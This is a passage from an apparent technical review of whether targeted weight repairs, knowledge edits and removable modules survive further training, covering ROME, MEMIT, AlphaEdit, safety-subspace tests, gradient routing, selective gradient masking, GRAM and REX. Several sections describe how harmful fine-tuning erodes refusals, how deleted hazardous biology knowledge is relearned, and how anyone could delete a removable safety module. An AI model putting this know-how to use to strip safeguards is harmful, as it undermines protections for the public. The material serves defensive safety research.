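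Optimisers can also move frozen weights. Weight decay does this, as the earlier discussion of gradient masks explained. Momentum can too, because it adds a fraction of each step to the next one. If the fraction is 0.9 and a weight has just moved by 0.01 when a developer sets its gradient to zero, the weight moves by another 0.009, then 0.0081, and so on, for a further 0.09 in total. Mobahi and Bartlett mask gradients before the optimiser uses them, so weights frozen from the first step never build up momentum. A developer who freezes weights partway through training also has to clear their stored momentum.

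Rounding can keep weights fixed even when nobody meant to freeze them. The common bf16 number format stores only a few digits. Between 1/32 and 1/16, its values are about 0.00024 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight in that range leaves it unchanged after rounding. At a learning rate of 0.0001, *What Should We Freeze?* estimates that rounding cancels typical updates to 35.2% of Qwen3-1.7B's feed-forward weights. A repair might therefore survive one training run but fail in a later one that uses a more precise format.

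Developers can compare the frozen weights with a saved copy to see whether the optimiser has changed them. The comparison would also catch changes in normalisation if it included the normalisation settings and running statistics.

### The test that settles a particular case

A developer can check whether input drift broke a repair by adapting the signal-copying test that Lee and colleagues used to locate lost refusals. The developer runs the repaired cases through a copy of the network saved just after the repair and records the repaired part's output. The developer then runs the same cases through the further-trained network, replacing the part's current output with the recorded one. In the opening example, this replaces 0 with 2.

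If restoring the part's output from before the further training brings back the corrected behaviour, the part's changed inputs caused the failure, provided a check has shown that the part itself didn't change. If the behaviour doesn't return, later layers now use the part's output differently or other weights have bypassed it. In a transformer, the developer should restore only what the part adds to the residual stream, because restoring the whole stream would also undo changes made elsewhere.

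The reverse swap, which puts the part's current output into the saved network, is also useful because it shows whether the drift alone would have been enough to break the repair. Repeating both swaps with an unrelated part of the same size shows how much disruption any swap causes.

If drift is to blame, the next step is to find its source. *What Should We Freeze?* splits the total change in the part's input, D, into contributions from each group of earlier weights. If removing one group's contribution, G, left the others the same, the fraction of squared drift remaining would be

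1 − 2 × (G · D) / |D|² + |G|² / |D|²

In the opening example, D is −1.2. Suppose attention layers contributed −1.5 and feed-forward layers contributed 0.3. Freezing the attention layers would leave 1 − 2.5 + 1.5625 = 0.0625, or about 6% of the squared drift. Freezing the feed-forward layers would leave 1 + 0.5 + 0.0625 = 1.5625, or about 156%, because their change had partly offset the drift from the attention layers.

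On Qwen3-1.7B, the formula predicted that freezing attention would remove 43.4% of the squared drift. Retraining the model with attention frozen reduced the drop in scores on the old tests by 57% to 68%, depending on the number format. Drift and test scores are different quantities, and the other layers also changed less once attention was frozen. The calculation can therefore suggest what to freeze, but the developer has to train again from the repaired copy to see whether the repair survives.

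## Whether edited facts last as long as learned ones

A language model learns most of its facts from many passages over a long training run, whereas a knowledge edit writes a fact directly into selected weights. Experiments suggest that edited facts often fade sooner than learned ones under the same fine-tuning, but the gap depends heavily on the editing method, and its cause is uncertain. If edited facts do fade sooner, repairs need more protection than the rest of the network.

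### How ROME writes one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the signals for the subject's name so that the model often failed. They then restored one internal signal at a time to see which ones brought back the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single layer-15 signal at the end of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention at this position.

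Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The *key* is the pattern of neuron activations that a name produces, and the *value* is what the matrix outputs in response. To make the earlier edit from Lyon to Lille, ROME first computes the key by placing the agency's name after 50 random snippets of text and averaging the activations. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Lille", with a penalty for changing what the model says the agency is. Finally, it changes the matrix W so that the key k produces the new value v:

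new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how strongly other keys use each of the matrix's inputs, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The update has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

For example, suppose one output is 1 and should be 3, the key is (2, 1), and the two inputs are uncorrelated across other keys, with average squares of 4 and 1. Then C⁻¹k is (0.5, 1) and Λ is 2 / 2 = 1, so ROME adds 0.5 to the first weight and 1 to the second. The output rises by 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, to 3. ROME changes the first weight less because changing it would affect other facts more.

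### Writing thousands of facts

ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed for large batches, instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as strict and relaxed versions of the same objective. If K holds the new keys and R the amounts by which the current outputs fall short, MEMIT's update for one layer is

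Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In the example above, this raises the output only to 2.33, because raising it to 3 would disturb the old facts too much. MEMIT can give the old facts more or less weight by scaling C.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, using layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each layer contributes about the same amount. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

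*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a form of gradient projection to this calculation. It finds the directions that existing keys use most and removes them from the edit, leaving what the paper calls the null space. It also penalises large updates and any change to the outputs for earlier edits.

### How many edits survive fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first released in November 2025). They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which uses a small trained network to turn a gradient into an edit. They then fine-tuned the models, mostly on commonsense reasoning questions. They also tried DeepSeek but dropped it because too few edits worked in the first place.

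The table shows the percentage success rate on zsRE, a set of factual questions, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and number of edits | MEMIT, before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning | AlphaEdit, before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 100 | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
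| GPT2-XL, 100 | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| GPT2-XL, 10,000 | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
| Llama2, 100 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |
| Llama2, 10,000 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of edits fell by an average of 38.10% after full fine-tuning, 28.71% after LoRA and 29.88% after DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. These are relative falls, so a drop from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. Each figure is an average over the three models in the table, for MEMIT and AlphaEdit on zsRE. The LoRA and DoRA labels seem to be swapped, because the paper's success rates give 29.88% for LoRA and 28.71% for DoRA. The small difference between the two methods is therefore not good evidence that either is safer.

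The 38.10% average combines very different results across models. Full fine-tuning lowered success by 4.5% in GPT-J, 35.4% in GPT2-XL and 74.4% in Llama2. In GPT-J and GPT2-XL, it lowered success less on average than LoRA did, so its overall figure is higher than LoRA's only because of Llama2.

Relative falls can also understate the loss, because a model answers some zsRE questions correctly without any edits. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% in the ROME experiments. Full fine-tuning lowers AlphaEdit's score in that model to 18.0%, which is a relative fall of 81%, but the edits are probably gone entirely.

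The study also reports the share of individual edits that stopped working. The highest on zsRE is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA. This is inconsistent with the success rate, which fell from 89.8% to 50.0% in the same test. If each edit either works or fails, at least 44% of the edits that had worked must have stopped working. The success rates are probably the better guide, because the study reports them in full for every setting.

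More edits made the loss worse in some models. With MEMIT and LoRA, the relative fall grew from 10% with 100 edits to 31% with 10,000 in GPT-J, and from 27% to 68% in GPT2-XL. Llama2 didn't follow this pattern, partly because so few of MEMIT's edits succeeded at 10,000 that there was less to lose. Large numbers of edits also damage each other before any fine-tuning. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that GPT-J's performance declined gradually over up to 2,000 sequential MEMIT edits.

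The fine-tuning data also mattered. With 100 MEMIT edits, GPT-J scored 89.9% after Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on commonsense questions and 75.6% after they fine-tuned it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They suggest that training on knowledge-rich data removes more edits.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits fade

Fine-tuning usually lowered AlphaEdit's success rate more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama2, LoRA lowered MEMIT's success rate by 9.7 points and AlphaEdit's by 35.4. But AlphaEdit often started with a higher success rate. With 10,000 edits to the same model, it started 36 points ahead of MEMIT, and the two ended about three points apart. In GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit was still ahead after LoRA. Its weakness is clearest under full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL, which removed almost all of AlphaEdit's edits but didn't lower MEMIT's success rate.

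Cheng and colleagues suggest that the edits are vulnerable because they lie in the null space. Existing knowledge hardly uses this space, they argue, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalise changes there, and new information can overwrite the edits freely. One problem with this explanation is that plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix only along directions in which its inputs point, because the gradient is an error multiplied by an input. If the new text produced no signals in the null space, training would leave an edit there unchanged. The explanation works only if the new text uses directions that the old text didn't.

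The other problem is that AlphaEdit's null-space projection may have little effect. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*FisherEdit*, 2026) found that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the projection removes only a few dozen directions out of thousands, which leaves most edits almost unchanged. When they switched the projection off but kept the penalty on large updates, the edits worked about as well. Removing more directions protected unrelated facts better but made the edits less successful. They used a different model from those in the table, so their result doesn't rule out the null-space explanation. Making the same edits with and without the projection, then fine-tuning both models, would test that explanation directly.

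### Edits that start working after fine-tuning

Some edits failed at first and then worked after fine-tuning on unrelated data. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning raised the success rate from 77.9% to 81.2%. One edit was supposed to make English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning it answered "English".

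Cheng and colleagues think that edits made in the same batch can conflict. An edit that makes "Russian" more likely for one person might make "English" less likely for another, and if fine-tuning removes the first edit, the edit to "English" can start to work. Alternatively, fine-tuning might make common words more likely. The successful answers they list are mostly common words such as "English", "Islam" and "piano", while one of the lost edits had the target "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. Some edits might therefore appear stable only because their targets are common words. Fine-tuning an unedited model in the same way and asking it the same questions would show how many.

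### Edited facts and original facts compared

Cheng and colleagues measured how edits decline but didn't compare them with facts the model had learned by itself. Wen and Zhang made that comparison in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025). They took 50 facts that a model had learned and edited each to a false version, such as Apple being the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, and left another 100 learned facts unedited. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, other facts, film reviews or instructions, after removing text that shared key words with the tested facts.

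In GPT-2 XL, edited facts generally survived less well than original ones. The results for Llama3-8B after instruction training show how much survival depended on the editing method. "One-layer training" means ordinary training on the new fact in a single layer. MALMEN, like MEND, uses a second network to calculate the edit.

| Editing method | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|
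| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| One-layer training | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With only 50 edited facts, small differences mean little, but ROME's 45-point gap is much too large to be chance.

Most of the loss of original facts happened before fine-tuning. Editing the model lowered the share it retained from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning then changed that share very little. An unedited GPT-2 XL also retained a similar share after fine-tuning. It seems that about a fifth of the original facts were vulnerable to almost any disturbance and the rest were robust. MALMEN's edits survived about as well as the original facts overall, so being an edit doesn't by itself make a fact fragile.

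The ranking of methods also depended on the new training data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's and MEMIT's edits did worst after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but ROME's did best after training on short factual statements in the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang think this is because ROME ties a fact to a particular format.

When an edit was lost, the model rarely returned to its original answer. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile. ROME raised "Apple" to 99.2%. After two passes through the web text, the leading answers were "Intel" at 24.7% and "Nokia" at 14.7%, and "Microsoft" wasn't in the top three. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when an answer edited from Paris to Philadelphia later became London. This suggests that part of the edit survived, since the old answer stayed suppressed after the new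 one had faded. If the correction of a false fact is lost, the model will probably give a new wrong answer of the same kind.

### Training around the edited layer

Freezing edited layers helped edits survive further training in Wen and Zhang's experiments. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, then trained only the layers after a chosen point. The later that point was, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones.

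In these runs, neither the edited weights nor their inputs could change, which rules out overwriting and input drift. The edits that still failed when training started earlier must have failed because later layers had begun to use the edited layer's output differently. The runs with fewer trainable layers needed more passes through the data to reach the same loss, so their advantage doesn't come from having learned less of the new text.

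In another test, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and then trained only five layers at a time. Edits lasted least well when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and better when they were further away. Which layers were trained made little difference to how well original facts lasted. Overwriting therefore accounts for much of the loss of edits made with ROME and one-layer training, as freezing the edited layer would suggest.

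Cheng and colleagues appear to contradict Wen and Zhang. In Llama2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits, they report a success rate of 98% after training all layers, 66% after training only the edited layers, and 72% after training only the others. With 1,000 edits, the rates are 90.6%, 57.8% and 60.3%. They conclude that freezing the edited layers removes more edits than training all layers. But the 98% and 90.6% are identical to their DoRA results for GPT2-XL, while their DoRA results for Llama2 are 61% and 56.9%. If they used the GPT2-XL figures by mistake, freezing the edited layers preserved slightly more edits than training all layers, as Wen and Zhang found.

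Even so, more than a quarter of the edits that had worked failed without any change to the edited layers. AlphaEdit changes several layers, and training the layers before or between them can still shift the inputs that the edited layers receive.

### One place and one phrasing

Wen and Zhang propose two reasons why edits are fragile. An edit is stored in one or a few layers, whereas a learned fact is probably spread over many. An edit also comes from a single phrasing, whereas a model meets a learned fact in many different forms. (ROME does place random text before the name, but it uses the same factual prompt every time.)

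Their data exclude some other explanations. The edits started out strong, with an average probability above 99% for their target answers, compared with around 60% for original facts. Contradictory text is an unlikely cause, because they had removed passages that mentioned the subjects. General damage to the model would have affected the original facts too.

But the two groups still differ in several ways. All the edits were false and all the original facts were true, so the edits conflicted with whatever else the model knew about the subject. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) suggests that this conflict matters. The researchers trained models on many varied synthetic documents that supported an invented claim. The models often came to treat the claim much like real knowledge, but claims that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle even after this training.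 However, the researchers tested whether the claims held up when challenged, not whether they survived further training.

The original facts had also appeared many times during pretraining, so repetition may matter more than variety. Editing each fact until the model is nearly certain of it might itself be harmful. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that edits interfere with each other when the model fully learns one fact before moving to the next. Going through all the facts repeatedly in small batches worked much better.

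The results for the editing methods don't fully fit the location explanation either. MEMIT spread its edits over six layers, but they survived less well than ROME's single-layer edits. MEMIT also wrote ten facts at a time while ROME wrote one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether spreading edits helps. MALMEN edited only the last six layers of each model, and its edits did best in most tests. Confining an edit to a few layers therefore doesn't necessarily make it fragile, although late layers may be safer than early ones.

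### A direct test of phrasing

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, came closer to isolating the effect of phrasing. They taught Qwen3-4B an invented fact, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled, and then ten more. They used either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples for the first fact, and did the same for the later facts, giving four combinations. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model answered correctly at the end, averaged over 24 such facts.

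| First fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Varying the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average. Varying the first fact had no clear effect on retention (a change of −2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.2 to 4.1), although variety did make a new fact easier to use in reasoning.

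This counts against the phrasing explanation and against the idea that spreading a fact through the network is enough to protect it. For each fact, the team merged a LoRA update into the attention and feed-forward matrices of every layer, but facts learned from repeated statements still mostly disappeared when the later training was repetitive. In another of the team's tests, keeping successive LoRA updates in nearly separate directions made little difference, raising the share of correct answers from 44.4% to 46.7%.

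However, LoRA training differs from a ROME edit, and learning more facts differs from ordinary fine-tuning. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so the benefit of varied later facts may come partly from smaller updates. Still, in both this study and Wen and Zhang's, survival depended heavily on what the model learned next.

Some of these lost facts were probably still stored in the model. After twenty repetitive lessons, O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model could no longer answer any question about a fact. In the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when first taught. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, possibly because the newer lesson interfered with recall of the older one. The team didn't try to recover the lost facts, so this evidence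 is indirect.

### Edits designed to last

Most research on durable edits tests whether they survive further edits. *ForgetBench* (2026) measures this with a forgetting curve, which gives the average success rate of edits after a given number of later ones. *MetaKE* (2026) found that most methods perform worse on GPT2-XL as the sequence grows from 100 to 5,000 edits, and that AlphaEdit is noticeably worse by the end. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and gives examples from Llama-3-8B in which early edits still work after 20,000 edits in total. FisherEdit uses the importance measure from elastic weight consolidation to keep each edit away from the weights that matter most to the model's general predictions.

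Edits that survive later edits may not survive fine-tuning. AlphaEdit was built for long sequences of edits, yet full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL and Llama2 removed most of its edits. An editing method can limit where its own later updates go, but fine-tuning may not follow the same limits. Cheng and colleagues suggest two ways to protect edits during fine-tuning, though they test neither. One penalises changes in the activations of the edited layers, and the other keeps updates out of the directions that the edits use.

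### Separating location from phrasing

A tester could separate the two explanations using MEMIT alone, because both the layers it modifies and the prompts it uses to find each value can be chosen. The tester would write the same facts into four copies of a model, one for each combination of one or six layers and one or twenty phrasings. The facts should be about invented people or places, so that the model has no old answer to contradict, and each copy should receive the same number of facts at a time.

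The tester should also compare only facts that all four copies answer correctly in wordings that none of the edits used. Otherwise, an edit made from one phrasing might look fragile only because it never worked for other phrasings. The tester should record the size of each weight change too, since larger changes may last longer. All four copies would then train on the same ordinary text until they reached the same loss.

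If the one-layer versions keep 40% of their facts and the six-layer versions keep 70%, whatever the number of phrasings, that would point to location as the cause. The same gap between versions with one phrasing and versions with twenty, whatever the number of layers, would point to phrasing. If only the version with six layers and twenty phrasings lasts, the effect depends on the combination. If all four versions lose facts at the same rate while facts from pretraining survive, the cause is probably something else, such as how often each fact appeared in training.

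A second round with the edited layers frozen would help explain any effect of location. If one-layer edits fade because training overwrites them, freezing should close most of the gap between one-layer and six-layer edits. If the gap remains, spreading a fact over several layers must protect it in some other way, perhaps by making it less dependent on how any single later layer processes the signal.

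## Whether a behaviour can be confined to one removable part

A repair to one part of a network can last only if the behaviour it corrects doesn't also depend on weights elsewhere. In the experiments on bypass, deleted concepts returned, and refusals faded even when scattered weights were frozen, which suggests that ordinary training spreads a behaviour widely. One group of researchers has tested this directly for safety training. Others try to prevent the spread by choosing, before training, which weights may learn a subject.

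### The search for a safety subspace

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a model's weights along directions distinct from those of other training. A developer could then remove those directions from any later update and keep the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama family and three from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5.

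Researchers compared each model's weights before and after alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the difference, then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. Both updates were spread evenly across the ranked directions. Half of the directions held about half of each update's squared size, and random directions held just as much. If the strongest directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have lain along them more than the mathematics update did.

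The strongest alignment directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they generally strengthened useful and harmful behaviour together. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the Qwen models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then keeping only part of the update. Accuracy is the share of mathematics problems solved, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

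| Part of the update kept | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B harm | 3B accuracy | 3B harm | 7B accuracy | 7B harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
| Random half of the directions | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Strongest alignment half | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 1.60 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 | 0.73 | 1.99 | 0.81 | 1.96 |

In the 7B model, the alignment directions raised harmfulness by 0.12 more than random directions did and did not raise accuracy any further, which hints at some separation between the two. But when the team instead removed the strongest alignment directions, accuracy fell faster than when it removed random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Filtering updates this way therefore made the models safer only by making them worse at mathematics.

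Some other set of directions might still have been specific to safety, so the team also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. If two updates each have ten main directions out of 1,000 and share three, their overlap is 0.3, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning change safety in opposite ways, so if a region were devoted to safety, those two updates should overlap the most. Instead, the mathematics update overlapped most with the harmful update or, in models that the team had trained only on safe answers, with the safety update.

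The models' internal signals gave a similar result. Two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts.

These tests count against a linear split between safety and everything else, but they don't rule out every kind of localisation. Li and colleagues preserved most refusals during ordinary fine-tuning by freezing a block of middle layers. Both results can hold because refusals can depend on those layers even if many other abilities do too. A developer can therefore protect such a block, but can't expect to remove safety from it, or replace the block, without affecting other abilities.

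### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, propose choosing during training which part of a network learns a subject. Every example passes forward through the whole network, but in the backward pass a mask stops the gradient from reaching some of the weights. The mask depends on the example, unlike the masks used for freezing, which are the same for all data.

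To make a subject removable, they use three steps:

1. *Expand.* They add new neurons, with random weights, to certain layers.
2. *Route.* They train the network from scratch. On chosen words in texts about the unwanted subject, they cut the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, to zero or even below it, so the new neurons do most of the learning. Other text trains the network normally.
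3. *Ablate.* They delete the new neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The earlier bypass example, where a network computes (a + b) · x, shows why this helps. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the training examples have a target output of 1 at x = 1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5, so deleting b leaves half of the behaviour. If those examples update only b, then b rises to 1 while a stays at 0, and deleting b removes all of it.

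The method can also work when some labels are missing. Suppose only half of the examples are labelled. The labelled ones update b and the unlabelled ones update both weights, so b learns twice as fast as a, and training ends with b at 2/3 and a at 1/3. Deleting b then leaves a third of the behaviour. Filtering out the labelled examples before training would have left all of it, because the unlabelled half is enough to teach the behaviour.

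Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the designated weights produce the right answer, unlabelled examples cause little error, so the other weights have little left to learn. In one test, they routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single number in a model's residual stream. The words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose gradients they had not routed.

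One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. When some of these stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the unwanted stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the method was applied to more of the data.

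### A retraining test and its correction

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 virology terms, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text.

The team then trained the model for 32 steps on web text, followed by 20 steps on two virology passages. The loss ended 0.182 above its original level on virology and only 0.032 above it on web text, which they took as evidence that the removal was robust.

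A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the model had recovered its general ability from 32 different examples but was given only two passages, repeated ten times, to relearn virology. The team agreed and instead retrained the model on its original mixture of data, which includes some virology, repeating this with twelve different samples. The loss on web text again returned almost to its earlier level, but the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats above where it had been.

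A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct next word about 10% less probability on average. In the corrected test, virology was still harder to recover than general ability, but by much less than the original figures suggested.

### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a less damaging version of gradient routing developed through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Gradient routing blocks the error signal at chosen neurons, which also changes the gradients of the weights before them. Selective gradient masking instead lets the signal flow through the whole network and discards only the final updates to weights outside the designated part.

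Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

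Two filtered models served as comparisons. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first three columns of results show how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a high figure means a large drop in ability. The last column shows how many steps of retraining on biology each model needed to match one that had never had anything removed.

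| Method | General knowledge | Related sciences | Biology | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 350 |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, with a general penalty of about 5% (elsewhere the paper gives 6%). The penalty was larger in another experiment, where the team removed Spanish from a small bilingual model. The remaining English was about as good as a filtered model's after 80% of its training.

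For comparison, the team also retrained a model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal signals on an unwanted subject. The RMU model relearned biology in 50 steps, using about 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model needed 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of the biology text in its training data.

Tests of hidden knowledge need a control model that never learned the material, and the filtered models come close to that. The masked model matched them, so its remaining weights gave it little help in relearning biology. The masked model was also slightly worse in general, so it might have been slower to learn anything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models from earlier points in training, when their general ability equalled the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked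 model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, which suggests that some of the knowledge had survived in an easily recovered form.

Strong confinement also made the model worse at biology even before the reserved weights were removed. It did only as well on the subject as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Looser masking reduced that figure to 30%, but it also left the model with more biology after removal, equivalent to training with 88% less computation instead of 99% less. A developer who wants the model to stay good at biology for some users has to accept weaker removal for the others.

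### Imperfect labels

Labels for a real training set are never complete. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so filtering with it discards more than 8% of the training data.

Researchers measured the effect of missing labels in the bilingual model. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After removal, the remaining weights performed only as well in Spanish as if they had been trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This proportion fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

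*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject beside every feed-forward block. Text about a subject switches on and trains that subject's module and no other module. The separation was deliberately incomplete. In the main experiment, text about a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half the time. About a fifth of the batches of general text switched on and trained one random module, so that general ability would hold up whichever modules were active. The models had 800 million weights and were trained on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

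When half of the data had no labels, the model without its modules was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model and a model that learned each subject in a separate LoRA adapter were both as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. With complete labels, all three methods performed about equally well, so a developer with good labels could use the adapters, which are simpler.

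### Entangled abilities

Better labels won't help if the unwanted ability depends on the same knowledge as a useful one. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to know to make a biological weapon is general biology. Anthropic also warns that some abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly. The Wikipedia experiment shows a mild version of this, since removing biology also removed a lot of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry.

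Most of these experiments removed knowledge of particular subjects, which can be recognised in text. A behavioural fault, such as flattering the user or giving in to harmful requests, can appear in a conversation about any subject. The Ponkshe results suggest that safety overlaps with general ability after ordinary training, and no one has shown that routing would have kept them separate.

The closest evidence comes from a simulated agent that Cloud and colleagues trained to walk to either a diamond or a ghost. They could see which target it had reached in only some episodes, and they used those labelled episodes to train a separate module for each target. Using only the diamond module then steered the agent towards diamonds. With 5% of episodes labelled, the method did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. But the agent moved on a grid of 25 squares, and walking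 to one target needn't involve the other.

If a safeguard such as refusal depended on a single module, a developer could easily freeze and check it, but anyone who downloaded the model could delete the module.

### Knowing in advance what will need repair

Routing during pretraining requires someone to decide what should be removable before the network has learned anything, but most repairs address faults discovered later. In a test on children's stories, GRAM supported up to 20 subjects at once with a modest loss of separation, so a developer could reserve modules for many foreseeable problems, though not for a fault nobody foresaw. Members of the gradient routing team tried to apply their method by fine-tuning finished models and couldn't get it to work.

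In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more success with REX, a method that moves hazardous knowledge into a removable part after ordinary pretraining. REX applies to mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small feed-forward networks (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that are used most for hazardous text relative to general text. It adds copies of them and weakens the originals. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text. For general text, it switches the copies off and trains only the original experts. REX relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove the hazardous knowledge from the original experts, which gradually lose it because they are not trained on hazardous text. Additional losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies.

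On Intern-S2, one of three models tested, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%; guessing would score 25%. Deleting the same number of random experts left accuracy at 78.9%, so the copies held some of the knowledge, but much of it was elsewhere in the model. The team then applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model, which lowered accuracy to 29.6%.

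They next fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material taken out. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology test before and after this training, and includes a model treated only with RMU for comparison.

| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
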